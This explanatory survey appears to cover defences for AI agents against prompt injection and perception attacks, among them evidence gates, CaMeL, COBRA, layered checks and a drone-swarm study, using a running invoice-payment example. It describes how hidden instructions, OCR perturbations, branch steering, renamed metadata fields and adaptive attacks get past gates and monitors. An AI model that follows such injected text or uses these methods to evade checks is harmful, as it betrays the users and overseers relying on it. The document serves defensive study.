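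An action schema lists the facts that each type of action requires. Before clicking a button, the agent needs evidence that the button exists at that position, matches the user's task, and comes from a safe source. Before sending an email, it needs evidence that the recipient is trusted, the user intended the text, and any attachment is permitted.

The gate is an ordinary program that compares the schema with the certificates. It allows the action if every required fact has a certificate with enough confidence and trust. If evidence is incomplete but the action is reversible, the gate prompts the user. It blocks any action that the evidence contradicts or that lacks a required source.

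Zhang and colleagues express the remaining risk as a sum:

Pr[a false claim leads to approval] ≤ δ_schema + δ_impl + Σₚ εₚ

Here δ_schema is the probability that the schema omits a fact that matters, and δ_impl is the probability that a software fault lets the action bypass the gate. For each unsupported fact p, εₚ is the probability that a verifier wrongly certifies it. If δ_schema and δ_impl are each 0.5%, and there are two unsupported facts with εₚ of 1% each, the risk is at most 3%. The formula lets developers measure these probabilities separately, but it does not make any of them small.

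*Agentic Interpretation* (2026) applies a similar rule to software agents. The model can propose evidence, but only the surrounding program can accept and grade it.

### Three readings of one page

Each of the three verifiers reads a web page differently. One reads the DOM (document object model), the browser's structured version of the page code. Another runs OCR on the rendered page. The third reads the accessibility tree, a list of the page's elements with their names and functions, which browsers provide for software such as screen readers. As in PhantomLint's comparison for PDF files, hidden text appears in the DOM but should be missing from the OCR output. Text inside an image appears only in the OCR output. For questions about where content came from, the gate requires at least one verifier to report a trusted source and none to report an untrusted one.

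Verifiers' error rates can be multiplied only if their errors are independent. In that case, two verifiers that an attacker could each fool 10% of the time would both fail only 1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this does not hold when the attacker writes the web page and so controls its code, its appearance and many of its accessibility labels. They rely partly on information from outside the page: the user's instruction, the browser's record of the page's origin, and lists of approved sites.

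In tests of cross-checking, 40% of the attacks based on false beliefs passed the gate when there was only one verifier, and none passed with all three. However, all 100 attacks that targeted two unprotected verifiers at once passed. With protections in place, none of 300 joint attacks did.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had less success with a simpler cross-check. They placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertising banner, so that an agent trying to dismiss it would open the attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the DOM exposed the fake in static Google banners, where the code marked the frame as an advertisement, but not in HTML5 banners, where a cookie frame replaced that marking. A second model also checked the click, like re-captioning in the shopping agent, but a computed perturbation evaded it. These checks lacked the certificates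 and approved lists in Zhang and colleagues' design, but their failures show how an attacker can falsify a page's code and appearance so that the two match.

### One payment through the gate

Suppose the timber merchant posts his invoices on a web portal, and a clerk asks the agent to pay the latest one. Zhang and colleagues' five schemas cover clicking, typing, opening a web address, sending, and extracting data, so the firm would have to write its own schema for payments. That schema might require that the clerk requested the payment, the merchant is an approved supplier, the account matches the firm's records, and the amount appears on the invoice.

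1. The language model proposes paying €1,840.00 into the merchant's usual account.
2. The clerk's request and the firm's supplier records provide certificates for the request, the payee and the account.
3. The DOM and OCR verifiers both find "€1,840.00" beside the word "Total".
4. The gate finds a certificate for every required fact and allows the payment.

If the merchant hides an instruction to use a different account, the model may follow it and change its proposal. The gate then blocks the payment, because the new account appears only in untrusted page content and does not match the firm's records. In one of the paper's own cases, an attacker similarly hides a transfer instruction in a bill, and the gate blocks the transfer because a certificate marks the source as untrusted.

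A false total is harder to stop. If only the language model misreads the invoice, the OCR certificate contradicts it. If the OCR verifier is wrong but the portal stores the total as text, the DOM verifier contradicts the OCR result. But the merchant can upload a photograph of the invoice instead. The DOM then contains only an image reference, and the accessibility tree contains at most the merchant's description. If a perturbation makes the OCR verifier output "€7,840.00", its certificate supports the false total and the gate allows the payment. A schema that also required the total to match the purchase order would block the payment.

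A simpler check of the final click would probably miss the error too. *Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He et al., 2026) describes such a check, which compares a small image of the button with examples of permitted and restricted buttons, and separately compares the agent's stated reason with examples of acceptable and dangerous reasons. Either comparison can block the click. On 260 real screenshots, the check caught 87.4% of simulated clicks on the wrong element. But a "Confirm" button looks the same for any amount, and an agent that has misread the total will give an innocent reason for clicking it.

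### Different tests, different evidence

Zhang and colleagues' results are listed separately by setting in the table. Each percentage in the first four rows is based on 100 attacks.

| Test | Unsafe actions that passed |
|---|---|
| Lookalike characters, without image-hash hardening | 100% |
| Lookalike characters, with image-hash hardening | 0% |
| False accessibility entries, without an integrity check | 25% |
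| False accessibility entries, with an integrity check | 0% |
| Changes to content, in a test of the certificate parser | 0 of 493 |
| Changes to metadata structure, in the same parser test | 428 of 600 |
| Complete pipeline on constructed tasks | 0 of 140 |
| Live browser on constructed tasks | 0 of 85 |

Lookalike characters include letters from other alphabets that are hard to tell from Latin ones, such as the Cyrillic "а". An image hash, a short fingerprint of a picture's appearance, helps the OCR verifier detect such substitutions. The integrity check compares the accessibility tree with the DOM to catch entries for elements that are not on the page.

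These were two of four fixes. Before the fixes, 15% of 1,500 attacks passed the gate, and afterwards none of 1,700 did. Four kinds of attack still fooled the accessibility verifier every time, but the gate blocked them all with the help of the other verifiers.

The paper's largest test, with 7,488 recorded tasks, is much weaker evidence. Every certificate was assumed to be correct, so the test checked only the gate's logic.

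The researchers also asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether proposed actions were safe, and it approved 99% of the unsafe ones. The most cautious version of this judge still approved 79% of them and also rejected 29% of the legitimate actions. Models did much better in Chen and colleagues' tests of browser agents, where they flagged about three quarters of the injections they had followed. The tasks differed, so these figures do not show that a model is always a poor judge.

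### Who writes the evidence format?

In the parser test, Zhang and colleagues created certificates from stored task records and tried to corrupt them. Changing the content, for example with lookalike or invisible characters, never allowed an unsafe action. Removing or renaming metadata fields allowed one in 71% of cases.

An attacker who can rename the field that records a source does not need to forge a trusted source, because the parser may then fail to find the warning. A gate should block an action when required information is missing, but these results suggest that the gate did not treat some missing fields as missing evidence. A gate that applies its rules perfectly can still approve the wrong action if an attacker can change the format of the evidence it receives.

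Zhang and colleagues say that this attack requires compromised infrastructure, and they describe the parser as a minimal implementation. This defence is reasonable for a photographed invoice, because the firm's own software creates the fields. It is weaker for documents that already contain structured data when they arrive, such as some electronic invoices. For these, the firm's software would have to treat the supplier's fields as claims and create the trust labels itself.

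The other results also depend on attacks and fixes that the researchers wrote themselves. The 1,700 attacks are 100 variants each of 17 techniques, so the results are good evidence that the gate stops those techniques but weak evidence that it would stop others. None of the six attacks on OCR used a computed perturbation, although the verifier ran Tesseract, which Song and Shmatikov had fooled with such perturbations in 2018.

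The researchers calculate that the true failure rate could be as high as 2.67% for the 140 unsafe tasks in the complete pipeline and 4.3% for the live browser. Both figures apply only to tasks like the constructed ones. Legitimate work is probably also harder with creased receipts and badly coded supplier portals than with the synthetic pages. In another test, a simulated attacker had up to five tries per task and again nothing passed, but the researchers do not claim that the verifiers would resist an attacker who adapts freely.

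### Fixed rules and fixed plans

Other designs limit what the agent may do, regardless of what it concludes from its inputs. Bhattarai and Vu propose a gate that accepts only actions from a finite list. The language model suggests an action, a fixed program checks it against the firm's policy, and another program carries it out. Labels on data also restrict where information may go, for example to keep confidential material out of an outgoing email. If the developers implement the rules correctly and every action passes through the gate, no wording in a document can get a forbidden action approved. But Bhattarai and Vu state that this does not prevent harm through permitted actions. For example, the gate would allow a payment to an approved supplier even if the amount was wrong.

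CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, separates planning from untrusted data. As Foerster and colleagues explain, a trusted language model receives only the user's request and writes the plan as a program. A second, quarantined model processes documents or screens and returns values the program needs, but it cannot add steps to the plan. An interpreter runs the program and can enforce rules about which data each tool may receive.

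*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts CaMeL with a sandbox, which restricts a program's access to the rest of the system. If a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction may still cause the agent to send private data in a plausible message. CaMeL can check where the data came from each time the agent tries to send something.

Suppose the clerk asks a CaMeL agent to pay the timber merchant's invoice. The planner writes the following steps before any model opens the file:

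1. Extract the total from the invoice.
2. Look up the merchant's account in the firm's records.
3. Pay the total into that account.

The invoice contains a hidden instruction to use a different account. The quarantined model may read it, but the plan takes the account from the firm's records, so the instruction has no effect. Suppose instead that the invoice has no hidden instruction, but a perturbation makes the quarantined model return a total of €7,840.00 instead of €1,840.00. This is a valid amount and the plan is to pay the total, so the interpreter carries out every step correctly and pays €6,000.00 too much.

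Foerster and colleagues distinguish control flow from data flow. Control flow is the sequence of actions, which the plan fixes. Data flow consists of the values those actions use, and the invoice still supplies one of them, the payment amount. CaMeL's rules could require the clerk to approve any amount that comes from an untrusted document, but every invoice total does, so she would have to approve every payment.

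### Limits on amounts and destinations

The problem grows when an agent works on a screen, because the plan has to allow for many situations. For example, the plan may include buying a product if the displayed price is at most $50. An attacker who makes the model misread the price can then trigger a purchase the plan already permits. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering.

In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) found that 89.5% of branch steering attacks succeeded when the only defence was separating planning from data. Their system, COBRA, also decides in advance which destinations, tools and values each branch may use, and checks these limits when the agent sends a web request or calls a tool. None of the 199 attacks in the researchers' benchmark succeeded against COBRA. They built that benchmark to test COBRA's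 components, which favours it, but COBRA also blocked all 1,259 attacks within its stated scope from four existing benchmarks.

COBRA's limits on an agent depend on a reliable description of what a site's requests do. Without one, COBRA can restrict only which sites the agent contacts. In that case, all 14 attacks that misused another function of a permitted site succeeded, but COBRA blocked them all when it had approved descriptions.

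If the clerk had not given an amount and no authorised source could supply it, COBRA would ask her for it while writing the plan. If she typed €1,840.00, a payment of €7,840.00 would fail, but she would have had to read the invoice herself. A general limit of €5,000 would save her that work and block this error, but it would allow a false total of €4,840.00. A purchase order could supply the correct amount without COBRA having to ask her.

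Some transactions lack the data needed for a check. Zingrillo and colleagues give the example of an online checkout whose request contains item numbers but no price. COBRA would have to read the total from the screen, where an attacker may be able to fake it, so it cannot reliably enforce a limit.

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies different rules to different parts of one action. If a user asks an agent to email a summary of a web page, the page may determine the text of the message but should not determine the recipient. The paper's system, PACT, tracks the origin of each value and checks whether that origin is acceptable for the value's purpose. According to *PACE* (2026), earlier evidence cannot replace a check immediately before a tool runs, because the actual values only become available then.

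An invoice total does not fit neatly into PACT's categories. If the firm treats it as ordinary content, the false total passes, but if the firm treats it as a value that untrusted documents may not determine, it blocks every normal invoice. PACT's most detailed rules address this problem by letting a trusted procedure certify a value for one specific purpose. Matching the total with a purchase order could be such a procedure.

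### Sanitisers and provenance records

*Toward Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Abdel Moaty and Almutairi, December 2025) describes a system in which one component removes or rewrites suspicious text and another examines images with OCR, metadata checks and an image encoder. The image component blurs or covers regions with low trust scores. A provenance record stores the source and trust score of each passage and image region, and the system uses these scores to reduce the influence of suspicious content on the model. A validator checks the output before the agent acts on it.

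The system detected 94% of injections, compared with 52% for keyword filtering. A measure of how much low-trust content influenced the output fell from 0.24 to 0.07. The paper does not describe the test data in enough detail to judge these figures, and it reports no tests against adaptive attacks. Its claim of "provable safety" therefore goes well beyond the evidence.

Syed and colleagues use "provenance" differently from PACT, which bases trust mainly on a value's origin. Their score for text depends on whether a classifier detects an injection. The image component might find the merchant's pale grey line and cover it, but the text component would probably not give the false 7 a low score. The clerk could still use the record to trace the number back to the invoice afterwards, as with the boxes that OCR provides.

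### Delay, blocked work and the clerk's attention

The designs differ more in how much legitimate work they prevent than in speed. The studies used different tasks, so the rows below are not a ranking of the designs.

| Design | Time, computation or cost | Effect on legitimate work |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: certificates and gate | Under 200 milliseconds per task | 5 of 35 browser actions referred to the user |
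| Liu and colleagues: click check | About 14 milliseconds per click | 11.2% of correct clicks blocked |
| Foerster and colleagues: fixed plan | 1.9 times as many tokens | 57% of tasks completed that the unprotected agent could do |
| Zingrillo and colleagues: plan with limits | $0.63 per task with Claude Sonnet 5 | 38.8% of tasks completed, compared with 51.0% without the defence |
| Fan and colleagues: rules for each value | – | 38.1–46.4% of tasks completed |

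With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent using the fixed plan completed 57% of these tasks within five attempts, but only 28% on the first attempt. A planner that cannot see the screen has to anticipate everything that might appear there, and its plans had about 40 branches on average. Adding a second model to check what the first one saw raised token use to 6.6 times that of the unprotected agent.

COBRA's lower completion rate has a similar cause. Its limits rarely blocked legitimate work directly, with four false alarms in 138 harmless test runs. PACT completed 8 to 16 percentage points more tasks than CaMeL at the same level of security, but its automatic labels gave the correct origin for only 77.4% of values in a test on 20 real tools.

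Zhang and colleagues' gate referred five of 35 actions to the user, all of them browser actions involving sites that were not on the approved list. At that rate, a firm with 200 payments a month would have to answer about 29 questions. The number could be much lower for a firm that mostly pays the same suppliers, and 35 actions are too few for a precise estimate.

The number of questions does not measure how carefully anyone answers them. The clerk is unlikely to challenge €7,840.00 for a familiar supplier unless the prompt shows the invoice or purchase order beside the amount.

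## When layers of defence fail together

The firm that pays invoices could use three defences in a row, such as a text guard, a second model that checks the proposed payment, and a clerk who approves it. Suppose each misses 10% of attacks. If they miss attacks independently, as in the earlier example of two verifiers, the share of attacks that pass all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

But suppose all three layers rely on the same OCR transcript, and the merchant fools the OCR component in 8% of his attacks. In those cases, every layer receives the false total and has nothing to compare it with, so all three fail. In the other 92%, they work as before. The share of attacks that succeed is

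0.08 + 0.92 × 0.001 ≈ 0.081

or about 8.1%, which is 81 times as high. Improving the layers would hardly help. If each missed only 5% of attacks, the independent layers would together miss about 0.01%, but the layers with a shared transcript would still miss 8.0%.

The merchant can also try more than once. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 0.1% per attempt, 1,000 attempts give him about a 63% chance of at least one success. At 8.1%, he needs only 12 attempts for about the same chance.

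### What the multiplication assumes

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this arithmetic the real claim behind layered defence and objects that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Besides independence, the multiplication requires the 10% figure to hold for the attacks the system will actually face. The calculation for repeated attempts also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the defender never reacts.

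An adaptive attacker breaks most of these assumptions. A layer may miss 10% of the attacks in a fixed test set but nearly all of the inputs designed to pass it. The attacker can also search for one input that passes every layer, so layers that fail independently on ordinary attacks may still fail together on that input. Each failed attempt also teaches the attacker something, so the next is more likely to succeed.

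If a program always gives the same output for the same image, an attacker gains nothing by resending one that failed, so he has to vary it. A supplier whose first few invoices trigger alarms may not get to send many more. However, if the OCR component has published weights, the attacker can make most of his attempts on his own computer, where the firm cannot count them.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) measured how well language models resist repeated attacks. The most robust model tested, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries, but only 66% at the largest budget. If every query had the same chance of success, the 87% figure would correspond to a chance of about 0.09% per query, close to the 0.1% in the example. The chance probably varies a lot between targets, with some attacks succeeding after a few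 queries and others needing many more.

### How often two gates miss the same case

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested whether gates that check an agent's actions fail independently. The test set contained 1,119 proposed actions, of which the gates should have blocked 560. One gate used 174 fixed rules to search the text of an action for dangerous patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges.

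| Pair of gates | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges missed the same actions almost five times as often as independent gates would. Using judges from different companies made little difference. The rules and the judge missed the same actions about as often as independent gates would, but only seven actions passed both, so Yang does not claim to have proved independence.

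Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula that connects these figures. If two layers inspect the same input and miss it with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the probability that both miss it is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With ρ = 0, only the simple product remains. Yang's two judges have a correlation of about 0.43. The second judge still cut the misses by half, so it was worth having, but a builder who relied on the multiplication would have expected a cut of almost 90%.

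A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to the other layers. Yang extended the fixed rules with a set for cloud services, which lowered their miss rate by a fifth, but the new rules caught no dangerous actions that a group of three judges had let through. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions on its own, but it caught a few that three judges had let through.

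Fixed rules are still not sufficient. They missed 53% of a set of cloud and identity-management actions that they did not target. Yang's test also had no adaptive attacker, and every gate read the same description of the proposed action, so an earlier OCR error would have corrupted the input to both the rules and the judges.

These figures also depend on human reviewers. One judge often answered "review", which refers the action to a person. It missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they did not. The lower figure holds only if someone reads each referral and makes the right decision.

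### A drone swarm with five layers

Those studies tested layers that inspect text. *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (Homaei, Emami and colleagues, October 2026) simulated a system whose layers check reported observations before and after a language model uses them.

Three drones collect data from 20 sensors on the ground. In each of 30 time slots, a language model with 8 billion parameters decides which sensor each drone should visit. The model cannot observe the sensors itself, so a separate module gives it a report with three numbers for each sensor: the amount of data waiting, the remaining battery energy, and the path loss, which is how much the radio signal weakens on its way to the nearest drone. This module has the same role as OCR in the invoice pipeline.

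The attacker changes the report to make quiet sensors look urgent and urgent ones look quiet, by multiplying or dividing the numbers by three. The drones then neglect the urgent sensors, whose storage fills up until they lose data packets. Homaei and colleagues express the damage as a ratio:

Γ = average loss in the tested condition / average loss with no attack and no defence

The loss is the number of packets that overflow, plus one for each failed transmission. It averaged about 40 without an attack and 125 with an attack on the undefended swarm, which gives Γ = 3.13. A value of 1 would mean the attack did not increase the loss.

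The defence has five layers:

1. An integrity gate checks the report's digital signature and whether each number is physically possible.
2. A consistency check compares the path loss with a value calculated from the drones' routes, and the battery energy with a value calculated from earlier visits.
3. A bookkeeping check tests whether the waiting data has changed by a possible amount, given what the drones collected and a maximum of four new packets per slot.
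4. A schedule check corrects the model's plan if a few sensors get too many visits or one has gone more than 18 slots without any.
5. A governance layer keeps a log, and hands control to a fixed program if the other layers raise objections in at least four of the last five slots. This is the fallback mode, which uses no language model.

Homaei and colleagues then defined a ladder of attackers, each able to get past the layer that stops the one before:

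- The channel attacker changes the report in transit but has no key to sign it.
- The compromised node controls the module that writes and signs the report.
- The redundancy-aware attacker has the same control and knows the first two layers. It changes only the amount of waiting data, for which the system has no second measurement.
- The policy-aware attacker knows the first four layers and keeps every change within their limits.

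### A valid signature on a false report

A signature shows that the holder of a particular key produced a message and that nobody has altered it since. It therefore stops an attacker who alters reports in transit, because they cannot sign the altered version. It does not stop a compromised node, which signs its own false numbers, so the signature is valid even though the numbers are wrong.

The integrity gate's other test, which checks whether values are physically possible, did not stop the compromised node either. It limited some of the false values, but the attacker could still triple the reported amount of waiting data at one sensor and cut it to a third at another.

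| Attacker | Active layers | Γ | Time in fallback mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | None | 3.13 | 0% |
| Channel | 1 | 5.61 | 0% |
| Channel | 4 | 2.33 | 0% |
| Compromised node | 1 | 3.16 | 0% |
| Compromised node | 1 and 2 | 5.51 | 0% |
| Compromised node | All five | 2.24 | 93.6% |
| Redundancy-aware | All five | 1.02 | 1.8% |
| Policy-aware, with a copy of the model | All five | 1.08 | 0.7% |
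| No attack | All five | 1.03 | 0.3% |

Against the compromised node, damage was 3.16 with the first layer alone and 3.13 with no defence. The p-value was 0.81, meaning a layer with no effect would produce a difference at least this large about 81% of the time.

### Detection that made the damage worse

The consistency check rejected every false report from the compromised node, yet Γ rose to 5.51. After each rejection, the system used the last report it had accepted. Because the attack never stopped, the drones kept following the same outdated report while other sensors filled up. The attacker lost control, as the drones carried out his exact schedule in 0.2% of slots instead of 7%, but the swarm lost far more data than it would have with no defence. The signature check had the same effect against the channel attacker.

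Homaei and colleagues tested only this way of replacing a rejected report, so their result does not show that detection always backfires. Filling in the path loss from the drones' known positions might work much better.

With all five layers, the damage from the compromised node fell to 2.24, a clear improvement, but the swarm still lost more than twice as much data as normal, and the language model had no control of it for 93.6% of the time. The swarm lost exactly as much in every run without the bookkeeping and schedule checks, so they contributed nothing here. The study never ran the fallback program on accurate reports for a whole mission, so it does not show how much the language model adds.

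The schedule check did better on its own. It only corrects bad plans and does not detect attacks, but it lowered the channel attacker's damage from 3.13 to 2.33.

### What the policy-aware attacker could still do

The strongest version of the policy-aware attacker ran a copy of the language model. In each slot, the attacker tried eight false reports that the layers would accept and sent the one expected to do the most harm. This produced a Γ of 1.08, about 5% more loss than in the defended swarm without an attack. Most of the extra loss came from two of the 30 runs, and the average did not differ significantly from that of a simpler version without the model copy.

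The attacker with the most knowledge did much less harm than the compromised node because he had to stay hidden. He could change the reported path loss by only about 2% without the defence layers detecting him. An attacker with the same access who wants to sabotage the swarm and does not mind being noticed would do better to send crude false reports, because detecting them forces the swarm into fallback mode.

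The tight limits depend on information the attacker cannot change. The drones' routes are fixed in advance, and the drones send their delivery receipts to the defence over a separate link. Homaei and colleagues note that if the compromised node could also falsify those receipts, it could pass the bookkeeping check. The limits also depend on the size of the area. The simulated area is only 100 metres wide. In an area 2 kilometres wide, the test for physically possible values would allow about twice as much distortion in the worst case.

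Surveys of robots and other physical systems describe the same danger more generally. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, warn that attacks on perception can lead to unsafe actions without high-level checks detecting them. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, collected 61 records of defences and found that they concentrated on the robot's actions and operation, while the integrity of its picture of the world received less attention. They list getting defences to work together across layers as an open problem.

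### Fixed tests and attackers who know the defence

Homaei and colleagues designed their attackers to target the defence, which is still unusual. Researchers more often test a new defence on a fixed collection of known attacks and report that almost none succeed. Later, someone reads the paper and designs an attack for that defence.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model produce content it should refuse). Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues used automated search, reinforcement learning, gradient-based methods and a competition with more than 500 human participants to raise the rate above 90% for most of the defences.

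Every type of defence tested was vulnerable. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences that mark or repeat trusted text in the prompt, but adaptive attacks succeeded over 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Three of four detectors placed around the model failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. Another defence runs the model a second time with a task the attacker is not supposed to know. The attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know about this defence and 95% of the time when the attacker did.

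These figures show whether an attacker with ample resources can break a defence, not how often a merchant with one emailed invoice would succeed. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computation, and in the detector tests the attacker received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. The attacks were also in text, so a real attacker who had to get them through a camera and an OCR component would find it harder.

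Automated attacks probably understate the risk. On a selected set of scenarios, the search method succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time.

Research in 2026 has supported the main finding, though some tests showed smaller differences. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack on each of several defences with the most successful adaptive attack. On one small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. Some of the defences that did best on fixed tests let through up to half of the adaptive attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that a guard classifier reduced one adaptive attacker's success rate from 74% to 3%. A different kind of attacker reached 19% against the same guard with a thirtieth of the effort,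 so testing a defence against one adaptive attacker doesn't show how well it resists others.

The most encouraging result comes from *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026). An attacking model tried to extract secrets from nine defended systems, revising its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the defended model to protect itself eventually failed. No secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks when ordinary program code checked the model's responses before delivery.

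This check is comparatively easy because a program can search a response for a secret it already has, whereas the firm's software may not have the correct invoice total. Even if the 15,000 attacks were independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.02%. At that rate, 1,000 attempts would have an 18% chance of causing at least one leak.

It is less clear whether this advantage extends to defences that control an agent's actions from outside the model, such as CaMeL. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a test in which the attacker knows the policy, forges labels about where data came from wherever possible, and tries to persuade users to approve harmful actions. According to the paper, the outcome is unknown, and near-zero attack success rates would be real evidence that these defences are stronger than the earlier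 ones.

### The case for more layers, and the objections

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that no single safety technique is reliable enough where failure would be very serious, so a system needs several. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) adds that several detectors that work differently are harder to evade at once than one improved detector. Yang's results for rules and judges support this for ordinary attacks. Layers can also help each other by doing different jobs. In the drone swarm, the consistency check exposed the false reports, but the damage fell only when another layer took over control.

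Nasr and colleagues are more sceptical about adding detectors. Their attacks still worked against several detectors combined. But they consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, who may well be the majority.

Each layer of defence is another program that an attacker can target or that can fail in its own way. In the shopping agent, a checker that received the same false caption made the attack more successful, and the evidence gate approved unsafe actions when somebody renamed the fields it read. In the drone study, the signature check worked as designed, but adding it to the schedule check raised the channel attacker's damage from 2.33 to 4.14 because the system kept replacing rejected reports with old ones.

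Adding layers also increases false alarms. If three layers each wrongly stop 5% of legitimate invoices and their errors are independent, together they stop about 14%. Independence reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's test of seven combined safeguards, the system refused 83% of harmless requests, although figures for the separate safeguards had suggested 60%. Many of those requests resembled harmful ones, so ordinary users would see a lower rate. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) also note in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that safeguards can make an agent less useful or more expensive.

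The other objection is that layers can create false confidence. A firm that believes its three layers miss 0.1% of attacks may stop checking payments by hand, or give the agent access to a larger account. If the true figure is 8.1%, the firm could be worse off than with one layer it did not trust. But this objection applies more to untested estimates than to layers, and testing the complete system against an attacker who knows it would expose much of the error. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that estimates from separate tests overstated the complete system's performance wherever the data were precise enough to tell.

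Official guidance supports layered defences but does not treat the number of layers as a measure of safety. In SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, NIST asks organisations to place controls at several layers and make sure they reinforce each other. It also recommends using diverse technologies to protect against failures that components have in common. NIST does not specify there how different two components must be, and Yang's results suggest that two language models from different companies may not be different enough.

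For prompt injection, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre emphasises fixed safeguards that limit what a system can do more than keeping malicious text away from the model. He also recommends monitoring, including for failed tool calls, which may come from an attacker who is still refining an attack. Monitoring helps defenders stop repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, blocking an attacker after ten failures limits their overall chance to about 1%.

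Monitoring would help the firm more against hidden instructions than against misreadings. If a merchant's hidden instruction fails, there may be a blocked payment or a guard's warning in the log. If his perturbation fails, the OCR component may output the correct total. The firm then pays him €1,840.00 as usual, and he can try again with the next invoice.
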